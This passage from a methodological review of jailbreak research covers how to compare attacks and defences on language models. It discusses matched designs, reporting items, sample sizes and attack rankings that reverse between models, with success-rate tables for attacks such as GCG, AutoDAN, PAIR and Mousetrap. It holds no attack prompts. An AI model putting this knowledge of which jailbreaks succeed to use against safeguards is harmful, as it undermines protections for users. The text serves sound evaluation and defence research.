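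The study ran six models in four set-ups (a direct call and three scaffolds) on 2,617 items from four benchmarks. It covers bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, not jailbreaks, but the design would suit a jailbreak study. Its results also show why averages need an interaction test. On the sycophancy items, a scaffold that splits the task into parts lowered measured safety by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Averaging those two results would make the scaffold appear to have almost no effect.

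### What each kind of pair isolates

| Pair | What it isolates | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint with one setting changed | The setting's effect on these weights | Suitable sampling settings, tokens left for the answer, the developer's training for each mode |
| Two post-trainings of one base model | The combined effect of everything that differs between the post-trainings | Training examples, objective, amount of training, default prompt |
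| One training recipe run with new seeds | Variation between training runs | Starting weights, order of the data, hardware noise |

Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off changes one setting on a single checkpoint, while comparing OLMo 3 Instruct with OLMo 3 Think involves two post-trainings of the same base model. Researchers who train their own models can match two post-trainings more closely. Latif and colleagues tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B with evolution strategies, a method that tests random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. They trained two versions with the same data, reward, sampling settings and seed. The only difference was a penalty that kept one version's weights close to their starting values. That version's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower (interval 1.6 to 6.1), and the researchers can attribute the difference to the penalty in this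 training set-up.

They also trained a third version by reinforcement learning. Its unsafe rate was 15.2%, against 9.9% for the version with the penalty. But the third version was trained on 1,000 prompts instead of 30, with a different training budget, so we can't tell from the gap which training algorithm is better.

All three versions came from a single training seed, so their confidence intervals cover variation between requests but not between training runs. Repeating the training with new seeds would show whether a gap between two methods is larger than the usual gap between two runs of the same method. Rerunning post-training with a new seed takes much less compute than rerunning pretraining, but Chang and colleagues found that it changes a model's weaknesses far less, so it can't substitute for new base models.

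### What to report

Other researchers can match a comparison only if they know how the original team ran it.

| Item | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier | One model name can cover several sets of weights, and a provider can change the model behind a name. |
| Rendered prompt, or its hash | It shows what the chat template actually produced. |
| System prompt | "Default" may mean a safety instruction, a neutral instruction or nothing. |
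| Thinking setting | The mode or effort level can change the ASR, and the judge may or may not read the trace. |
| Sampling settings | They affect the answers and how much extra attempts help. |
| Token limit | Reasoning can use it up and leave a blank answer. |
| Numerical precision | A result from compressed weights may not hold at full precision. |
| Attempts | An average over eight responses and a best-of-eight score answer different questions. |
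| Judge version | A new judge model, instruction or scoring script can change the rate without any change in the responses. |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. Comparing hashes lets another team check that its prompt is identical without anyone having to publish a harmful prompt.

Without detailed records, all of the following errors could have looked like differences between models or scaffolds. Gringras excluded 2,000 responses that were labeled as Gemini 3 Pro's but produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also excluded 66 GPT-5.2 responses whose stored prompts belonged to other test items. Of 625 empty responses, 519 had reached the output limit. In a separate test, a bug in the scoring code created a false gap of 48 points.

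Latif and colleagues list the software versions they used but didn't record the exact revision of the VibeThinker weights, so, as they note, reconstructing the experiment exactly requires their saved copy or its revision hash. They released the verdict on every response in their restoration test, which lets other researchers repeat the paired analysis. Releasing verdicts is safer than releasing harmful responses, but nobody can check the judge's verdicts without the text.

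### Reporting a range of configurations

A grid produces several success rates, and printing only the best one hides the rest. Maple and colleagues, who found that the best of nine PAIR variants did far better than the average, propose reporting every variant's rate, the mean and two further figures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and mean rates as a share of the best:

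$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. The table gives results for 36 variants of bijection learning on 100 HarmBench requests. Bijection learning is an attack that teaches the model an encoding in the prompt and then uses it.

| Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
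|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best rate of 17% overstates how well a typical variant works and understates how many requests are vulnerable to at least one variant.

Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. Adding variants that never work lowers the mean and raises the VSM, even though the attack hasn't changed. Union coverage gives the attacker 36 attempts per request, so part of its lead over the best variant may come from repetition. Running the best variant 36 times on each request would measure that part.

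Maple and colleagues varied the attack and held the target's set-up fixed, but researchers can extend the idea to the target's configuration. In the thinking example, they would report a reduction of 4 points with thinking on, 3 points with it off, and an average of 3.5 if both modes are weighted equally. If 80% of use had thinking off, the weighted average would be 3.2. For an attacker who can choose the mode, the relevant figure is the share of requests that succeed in at least one mode, which is at least 26% with the defence on.

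Researchers usually choose configurations that seem important rather than sampling them at random, so the spread in results doesn't estimate how much the rate varies across all deployments. *ASSERT* (2026), a measurement pipeline for auditing AI systems, therefore reports how results change across a set of reasonable choices without claiming that those choices represent a wider population.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

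A test of a well-defended model may produce no successful attacks at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result can establish. If all $n$ independent requests fail, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 520 requests in AdvBench, this is 0.57%, which rules out a 1% success rate at this confidence level but not 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still show no successes in 520 requests 59% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 requests.

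Comparing two rare rates is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a defence has halved a 1% rate, a study needs about 3,679 requests in each condition, even with a one-sided test. With 520 requests, the chance is 22.6%. Kaur's calculation treats the two conditions as separate samples. Pairing the results by request could cut the number needed to roughly a third if the defence stopped half of the successful attacks and caused no new ones. The reduction would be smaller if some attacks succeeded only with the defence in place.

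These figures also assume independent requests. If requests come in groups of $m$ similar ones whose outcomes correlate at $\rho$, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If requests come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. An attack that revises its prompt over a hundred steps counts as one trial, because each step depends on the ones before it.

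A study also has to state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2's model card, which reports problematic output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Readers can't work out the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were problematic.

### When a full grid costs too much

The main practical objection to crossing every setting is the number of model calls it requires. Gringras collected 62,808 responses in the main study, and some scaffolds call the model several times for each response. Every additional setting with two values doubles the grid. Crossing a defence with thinking mode, chat template, system prompt and temperature, with two values each, takes 32 cells, or 6,400 responses at 200 requests per cell.

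Researchers can avoid some of the work of a matched comparison by applying several judges to saved responses instead of running the target model again. Maple and colleagues add that many teams already try several configurations before choosing which one to publish, so reporting the others takes little extra effort.

To reduce the rest, researchers can use a fractional factorial design. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes this as testing a carefully selected subset of the combinations. The price is aliasing, which means that the data can't separate certain effects. Suppose a developer tests a defence in only four of the eight combinations of defence, thinking mode and chat template:

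| Defence | Thinking | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Native |
| On | Off | Minimal |
| Off | On | Minimal |
| Off | Off | Native |

The defence's effect is aliased with the interaction between thinking and template, even though each setting appears equally often with and without the defence. If the two combinations of thinking and template in the defended rows have an ASR 10 points higher than the other two, a useless defence would appear to raise the ASR by 10 points.

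This problem affects larger designs less. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five changes to the training of small language models using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. These combinations separate all the individual effects and two-way interactions if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. They don't include the model with none of the changes, so the researchers had to run that baseline separately.

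A similar half of the 32-cell defence grid would test each configuration only with the defence or only without it. A better plan is to halve the set of configurations and run each remaining one with and without the defence. Four settings give 16 configurations, and the developer could keep the eight that differ from a reference configuration in zero, two or four settings. This also takes 16 cells, or 3,200 responses, but every defended result has a matched baseline.

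The plan still separates the defence's average effect from its interaction with any single setting. It can't fully separate interactions between the defence and two settings from one another. For example, if the defence fails only when thinking is on and the system prompt is empty, the data may also fit a failure that depends on the template and the temperature.

Another option is to work in stages. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) uses a half-size design only to find which of five factors matter on average, and studies interactions in a smaller follow-up. In a jailbreak study, the first stage could discard an important setting that strengthens the defence in one thinking mode and weakens it in the other, because the two effects would cancel in the average.

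A fractional design mainly saves the work of setting up and running more configurations. If the total number of responses stays the same, each remaining configuration gets more of them, but the estimates don't necessarily become more precise. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites an earlier result that fractional and full designs of equal total size give estimates with the same variance when every effect is the same for every unit tested.

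### When someone wants to compare whole systems

A second objection is that a company choosing between two assistants gets each one as a package of weights, template, system prompt, thinking mode and defences, so it may reasonably compare them as sold. Suppose one vendor sells the example model with the defence on and thinking off, and another sells it undefended with thinking on. The 18-point gap is then the right figure for a buyer who cares only about this attack.

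The buyer's comparison supports a claim about the two systems but not about the defence. A developer who took the result as the defence's effect, installed the defence and left thinking on would get a 4-point reduction. The requests, the attacker's budget and the judge should still be the same for both systems, because they aren't part of either product.

It can be just as hard to decide what counts as part of a "method". The scaffolds that Gringras tested include their own internal prompts, so the study can't separate the effects of the structure from those of the prompts, and Gringras attributes the effects to each complete package. A defence that comes with a fixed system prompt raises the same issue. Testing the whole package is fine if people will install all of it, but a claim about one component requires a run without that component.

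Forcing identical settings on different models can also create systems that nobody uses. GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set the temperature, so Gringras could set it to zero only for the other models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which crosses models with methods of measuring their preferences, left reasoning on for every model. Turning it off would have removed one model from the study and made another perform worse. A safety comparison with reasoning forced off could likewise measure how much an unfamiliar state degrades a model's behavior.

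This problem mostly affects comparisons between models. To measure a defence, researchers can run each model in its recommended configuration, with and without the defence, and compare the reductions in attack success. Because each model's settings stay the same when the defence is added, differences in settings between models can't be mistaken for the defence's effect. If the reductions differ between models, either the weights or the settings could be responsible, and finding out which would require running at least one of the models in both configurations.

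## Findings that reversed on another model, and how many models a general claim needs

The same matched comparison can give opposite results on two models, as it did in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. The table shows the ASR in percent, as scored by their rubric judge, for four of their eight attacks on the same 50 requests.

| Attack | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
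| None | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| DeepInception | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| GCG | 18 | 34 | 28 |
| AutoDAN | 0 | 64 | 46 |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points on Vicuna but trailed it by 30 on Llama 2 and by 46 on Qwen3. GCG led AutoDAN by 18 points on Llama 2 but trailed it on Vicuna and Qwen3. A paper that tested only Vicuna would therefore have ranked both pairs in the opposite order from a paper that tested only Llama 2.

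Vicuna answered 24% of the requests with no attack. DeepInception's rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna are almost equal, but it added 30 points to the no-attack rate on Llama 2 and only 8 points, or four requests, on Vicuna. This baseline can't explain the reversals, because subtracting it from both attacks' rates on a model leaves the gap between them unchanged. The sampling settings can't fully explain them either. Qwen3 ran at a lower temperature and differed in other settings, but both reversals occur between Llama 2 and Vicuna, which shared all their settings.

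Nguyen and colleagues ran the benchmark once and claim no statistical significance. A reader can't run the paired test without the verdict on each request, but the totals put bounds on its $p$-value. On Llama 2, rewriting and AutoDAN never succeeded, so wherever the outcomes of a pair differed, the other attack had succeeded. That gives $p \approx 0.00006$ for DeepInception's lead and $p \approx 0.004$ for GCG's. On Vicuna, $p$ is at most about 0.03 for rewriting's lead and 0.04 for AutoDAN's, however the successes overlap. Only AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Qwen3 could easily be noise, with $p$ anywhere from 0.004 to 0.19. These figures don't correct for the number of comparisons or account for chance variation between search runs.

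The ranking of rewriting and DeepInception did reverse between models with the attacks as configured, but the cause is unclear. In this version of rewriting, the target model also rewrites the prompts and checks the answers for refusals, so changing the target also changes the attacker. Llama 2 may have resisted the rewritten prompts, or it may have rewritten them poorly or refused to rewrite them. The attacks also had different budgets. DeepInception moved ahead on Vicuna too after the researchers revised the budgets, so the ranking might be the same on all three models if the budgets were closer. The reversal also depends on the judge, since rewriting scored higher on all three models under both keyword matching and the fine-tuned classifier.

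The reversal between GCG and AutoDAN has better support. It appears with both keyword matching and the rubric judge, although GCG is ahead on every model with the classifier. An older and much larger study, which used different requests and a different judge, also found that the order depends on the model.

### GCG and AutoDAN across model families

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, with one judge, one token limit and greedy decoding throughout. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for three attacks on five models.

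| Model | Base model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 | 32.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 53.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | Llama 2 | 46.0 | 71.0 | 57.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | 69.5 | 75.0 | 58.8 |
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | 5.5 | 17.0 | 48.0 |

GCG led AutoDAN by 32 points on Llama 2 7B Chat, tied with it on Vicuna and trailed it by 25 points on Orca 2. All of these rates come from the same attacks, requests and judge, so the reversal is a true interaction between attack and model.

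Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates were stable across sizes within a model family and varied widely between families. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size. The first three rows of the table support the emphasis on training. These models share a base model and size, so the differences between them must come from post-training or the prompt format that goes with it.

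AutoDAN failed on Llama 2, possibly because the developer had trained the model through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people try to break it. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 0.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, against 39.0% on Vicuna 7B. The same training may block AutoDAN's prompts if they resemble the ones that red-teamers wrote, but HarmBench doesn't test this.

Another reversal has a much clearer cause. Mazeika and colleagues trained a defended model, R2D2, against new attacks that GCG generated throughout training. They compare it with Zephyr because both start from Mistral 7B and use much of the same training code. GCG's success rate was 64 points lower on R2D2 than on Zephyr, while PAIR's was only 10.8 points lower. As a result, GCG led PAIR by 10.7 points on Zephyr but trailed it by 42.5 on R2D2. The two models' post-training also differs in other ways, but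 training against GCG is the obvious reason its success rate fell so much more than PAIR's. This is also a true interaction between attack and model, so a comparison on a defended model may mostly reflect which attack its developers trained against.

### The dispute over suffixes that transfer

In those tests, GCG could search for suffixes directly on the open model under attack. A harder test is whether a suffix found on one model also works on others without a new search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Many readers concluded that these suffixes transfer to almost any model.

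Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that conclusion on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They repeated the search on three sets of source models from the 2023 paper, made three suffixes with each set, and measured how much each suffix raised the ASR above the rate for the plain requests.

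The suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Those from two of the three source sets worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. The suffixes did almost nothing on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, with an average gain of zero on three of them. Searching on the resistant models themselves didn't help. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B added only 4 points on average even on that same model.

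Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the 2023 paper, and they reproduced some of its findings, including the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found little transfer to GPT-4. Their study differed from the earlier one in its requests, in judging responses with Llama Guard instead of checking for refusal phrases, and in testing open models with preference-based safety training.

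They also found that results varied a lot between suffixes. The 2023 paper reported an ASR of 88% for suffixes searched for and tested on Llama 2 7B. In their replication, which used the same kind of judge, the best of three suffixes reached 84.6%, but the average was 50.0%. A paper that tests a single suffix, or reports only the best one, can therefore misrepresent what a typical search produces.

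#### What differed between the models

Meade and colleagues divide their models into those trained for safety on preferences, by RLHF or DPO, and those that only learned from example answers. The suffixes did not transfer to any model in the first group but did transfer to many in the second. Meade and colleagues conclude that preference training protects much better against these suffixes.

The system prompts complicate this conclusion. Meade and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Starling with Llama 2's safety prompt, but Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT with neutral prompts. OpenChat-3.5, which was trained only on examples, not preferences, also ran with the safety prompt, and the suffixes failed on it too. Gemma was the only resistant family run without a system prompt. For most of these models, preference training and the safety prompt therefore predict nearly the same results.

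Starling's resistance may depend heavily on the set-up. With the safety prompt, Starling-7B-alpha gave no harmful answers to 25 plain AdvBench requests. In HarmBench, what appears to be the same model complied with 65% of plain requests in the standard category. The requests and judges also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large makes it hard to attribute Starling's resistance to its weights. Its developers built Starling from OpenChat, which already resisted the suffixes in the set-up with the safety prompt.

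Meade and colleagues provide better evidence that post-training matters. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on several sets of example answers, using Llama 2's own chat template and safety prompt. One of the resulting models, trained on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, looked almost as safe as Llama 2 7B Chat itself, giving harmful responses to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across five benchmarks. Yet GCG broke all of the fine-tuned models in far fewer search steps than it needed for Llama 2 7B Chat, so learning to refuse plain requests had not made them robust. The base model and training format were the same, so the difference comes from post-training. It doesn't necessarily come from preference training, because Llama 2 7B Chat had also been through more extensive red teaming.

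HarmBench's results don't divide neatly by training method either. Mazeika and colleagues tested a transferred version of GCG, and the next table compares it with plain requests in the standard category.

| Target | Plain request | Transferred GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 16.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

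Transferred suffixes raised Baichuan 2's attack success rate by 50 points, even though its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, HarmBench's results match those of Meade and colleagues. However, hosted models may have changed between the studies, and Claude's interface included filters that the researchers couldn't remove.

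The same suffixes work on some models and fail on others. This is a true interaction, and it is enough to reject a claim of universal transfer, but its cause is still unclear. Testing Llama 2 and Starling without the safety prompt, and Vicuna with it, would be an easy first step towards separating the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

The more recent Jailbreak Foundry study by Fang and colleagues covers newer models and a wider range of attacks. It reran each attack on each target instead of reusing finished prompts, so its results show whether a method works on a new model. On GPT-5.1, the average ASR was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and six of the 30 never succeeded.

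The strongest attack on GPT-5.1, a variant of JAIL-CON, never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B and always succeeded on Qwen3-14B. Mousetrap was weaker than that variant on GPT-5.1 but succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, where the average for all attacks was 9%. A team that compared these two attacks on only one of the OpenAI models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other model. The harness, the judge model and each attack's settings stayed the same across targets, and the differences are too large to be sampling noise, so they look like real interactions between attack and target model.

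Search strategy is a weaker explanation for the reversal. Attacks that sample many prompts beat feedback-based ones on GPT-5.1 and lost to them on GPT-4, but the sampling group has only five attacks, and two of them are JAIL-CON variants with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. Since the group averages 50.9%, the other three must average about 23.5%, slightly below the feedback attacks' 26.8%. Search strategy is also confounded with how the attacks disguise requests. In the classification on Fang and colleagues' slides, three of the five sampling attacks encode or mask the request, while none of the six feedback attacks mainly does so.

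The ranking of two types of disguise also reversed between models. On GPT-5.1, attacks that put the request into code, a query or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2%, against 26.0% for attacks that encode or mask it. On GPT-OSS-120B, the formal attacks averaged 2.1%, while the 11 masking attacks must have averaged at least 7.5%, because Mousetrap alone contributes that much to their average. The reversal may depend on that one unusually successful attack.

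#### How faithful the reruns were

A reversal could also result from faulty reimplementation, and individual reruns produced rates from 16 points below to 20 points above the published ones. The average difference was close to zero (+0.26 points), partly because low reruns received extra repairs. The six repaired attacks had started an average of 16.2 points below their published rates.

Reimplementations of five attacks averaged a 66.5% success rate when written from the papers alone and 86.3% when written with access to the original code. The papers had reported an average of 77.0%. Access to the code raised the success rate of one attack, GTA, by 48.6 percentage points. Two teams that reimplement the same attack from its paper could therefore report very different rates on the same model.

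Jailbreak Foundry ran the same code against all ten targets, so a bad reimplementation would usually weaken an attack on every model. But Fang and colleagues checked 28 of the 30 reruns against the original papers' results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An attack with settings chosen for GPT-4 may do worse on GPT-5.1 than it could with other settings. The interaction between attack and model would still be real for the settings used, but retuning each attack for each target might change how the attacks rank.

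### Tested models as a sample

When an attack's lead varies this much between models, a claim about models in general has to treat the tested ones as a sample. Suppose a new attack beats an old one by 30 points on one model and by 5 on another, and loses by 8 on a third. The average lead is 9 points. The standard deviation of the three values is 19.3, so the standard error of their average is $19.3/\sqrt{3} \approx 11.2$. With only three values, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 from the $t$ distribution:

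$$9 \pm 4.30 \times 11.2 \approx -39 \text{ to } +57$$

The data are therefore consistent with the new attack being far better or far worse on average.

A paper could report a much narrower interval from the same results. If each lead has a standard error of 3 points, as it might with 200 paired requests, the interval for the average over these three models runs from about 6 to 12 points. This narrower interval applies only to these three models, while the wider one applies to the population of models they came from, if they are a fair sample of it.

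A random-effects model separates the two kinds of variation. It writes the measured lead on model $m$ as

$$d_m = \mu + b_m + e_m$$

where $\mu$ is the average lead in the population, $b_m$ is the model's own departure from that average, and $e_m$ is the error from testing a limited number of requests. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the $b_m$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired difference on one request, $M$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of requests per model, then

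$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{M}}$$

More requests reduce only the second term. With three models and this spread, the standard error would still be about 11 points even with unlimited requests.

Researchers making a general claim should therefore usually spread their requests over more models. In the example, testing three models with 200 requests each takes 600 requests per attack. Testing 12 models with 50 requests each also takes 600 but would cut the standard error to about 5.8 points.

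With the same spread and equally precise results on each model, the 95% interval would narrow as follows:

| Independent models | Margin around the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±48 points |
| 5 | ±24 points |
| 10 | ±14 points |
| 20 | ±9 points |

If the observed lead averages 9 points, a study would need about 21 models for the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true average is 9 points, it would need nearly 40 models for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Fewer models are enough when the lead is larger or varies less between models. For example, leads of 28, 30 and 32 points on three models would give an interval of about 25 to 35 points.

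Even if the average lead were known precisely, the result on the next model would be uncertain. If leads follow a normal distribution with an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 19.3, the new attack is worse on about 32% of models.

Kaur's bound for a test with no successes also applies to a claim that one attack is better than another on nearly every model. If the attack wins on all $M$ independently chosen models, the share of models on which it doesn't win could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/M}$ at 95% confidence. That bound is 63% after three wins and 26% after ten, and it takes 29 wins to fall below 10%.

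All of this assumes that researchers draw models at random from a defined population. In practice they choose models largely for convenience, and no one can sample models that don't exist yet. A $t$-interval also assumes a roughly normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that. The interval is best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty about untested models.

### Models from one lineage

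These calculations count independent models, but models with a shared origin often aren't independent. HarmBench has results for both GCG and AutoDAN on 19 models, and GCG's lead over AutoDAN has a standard deviation of 16.4 points across them. Among different sizes in the same family, the standard deviation is only about 3.7 points. GCG led by 32.0, 29.2 and 34.7 points on the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, so testing the second and third sizes added almost no information about how the lead varies between families.

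These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.95 between the leads on two model sizes from the same family. Two such models provide about as much information as 1.03 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for groups of similar requests. The 19 models come from 12 families, and some of them are related. SOLAR, Zephyr and R2D2 all derive from Mistral 7B, and AutoDAN led on all three.

Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Orca 2 share a base model, but comparing GCG with AutoDAN gave a different result on each. Researchers can't know in advance how closely results on two related models will agree for a new attack, so they should report each model's base model, developer and post-training. Five of the ten models in Jailbreak Foundry are from OpenAI, two are from Anthropic, two are from Meta and one is from Alibaba, so an unweighted average over them reflects OpenAI's training methods more than any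 other developer's.

Testing several model families doesn't remove the chance variation within each family. The best attack template remained the most effective in only 27% of pairs after a new pretraining run, and a study that tests one checkpoint per family can't separate this variation from differences between families.

### Averages that hide a reversal

The 19 HarmBench models also show that an average over models can be misleading. GCG had a higher ASR than AutoDAN on nine models and a lower one on ten, and the gap ranged from 34.7 points in GCG's favour to 25.0 in AutoDAN's. Their average ASRs, 54.3% for GCG and 52.3% for AutoDAN, hide these differences and make the two attacks look about equally good.

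The average lead also depends on which models are included and how they are weighted. Without the three Llama 2 Chat models, AutoDAN leads by 3.6 points. If each of the 12 model families has equal weight, it leads by 1.8 points. Each average is correct for a different mixture of models. A paper should report the result on every model beside any average and explain its choice of weights.

### When one model is enough

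One model is enough if researchers only want to show that a vulnerability exists. A verified harmful answer to an attack shows that the tested system can fail, whatever happens on other systems. Suffixes succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo even though they failed on Llama 2, and Meade and colleagues explicitly don't rule out that some suffix could transfer to the resistant models. Attackers, too, only need a method that works on the system they want to break.

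One model can also disprove a universal claim. Reliable failures on Llama 2 were enough to show that the tested suffixes weren't universal.

The reply doesn't cover rankings, however. Tests on Vicuna alone can show that AutoDAN breaks Vicuna, but not that AutoDAN is a stronger attack than GCG, because that claim is also about other models.

Even a claim that an attack worked on one model needs a baseline without the attack. Vicuna gives some harmful answers without any attack, so a harmful answer from it shows that the model is unsafe but not necessarily that the attack had any effect. The claim also applies only to the system tested. Vicuna is an old model, so a weakness in it is poor evidence about the assistants people use now.

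A developer that wants to know whether its own model is safe learns little from testing other models, so testing more attacks is a better use of effort. A test of GPT-OSS-120B that happened to include only the attacks that never succeeded would have missed its weakness to Mousetrap.
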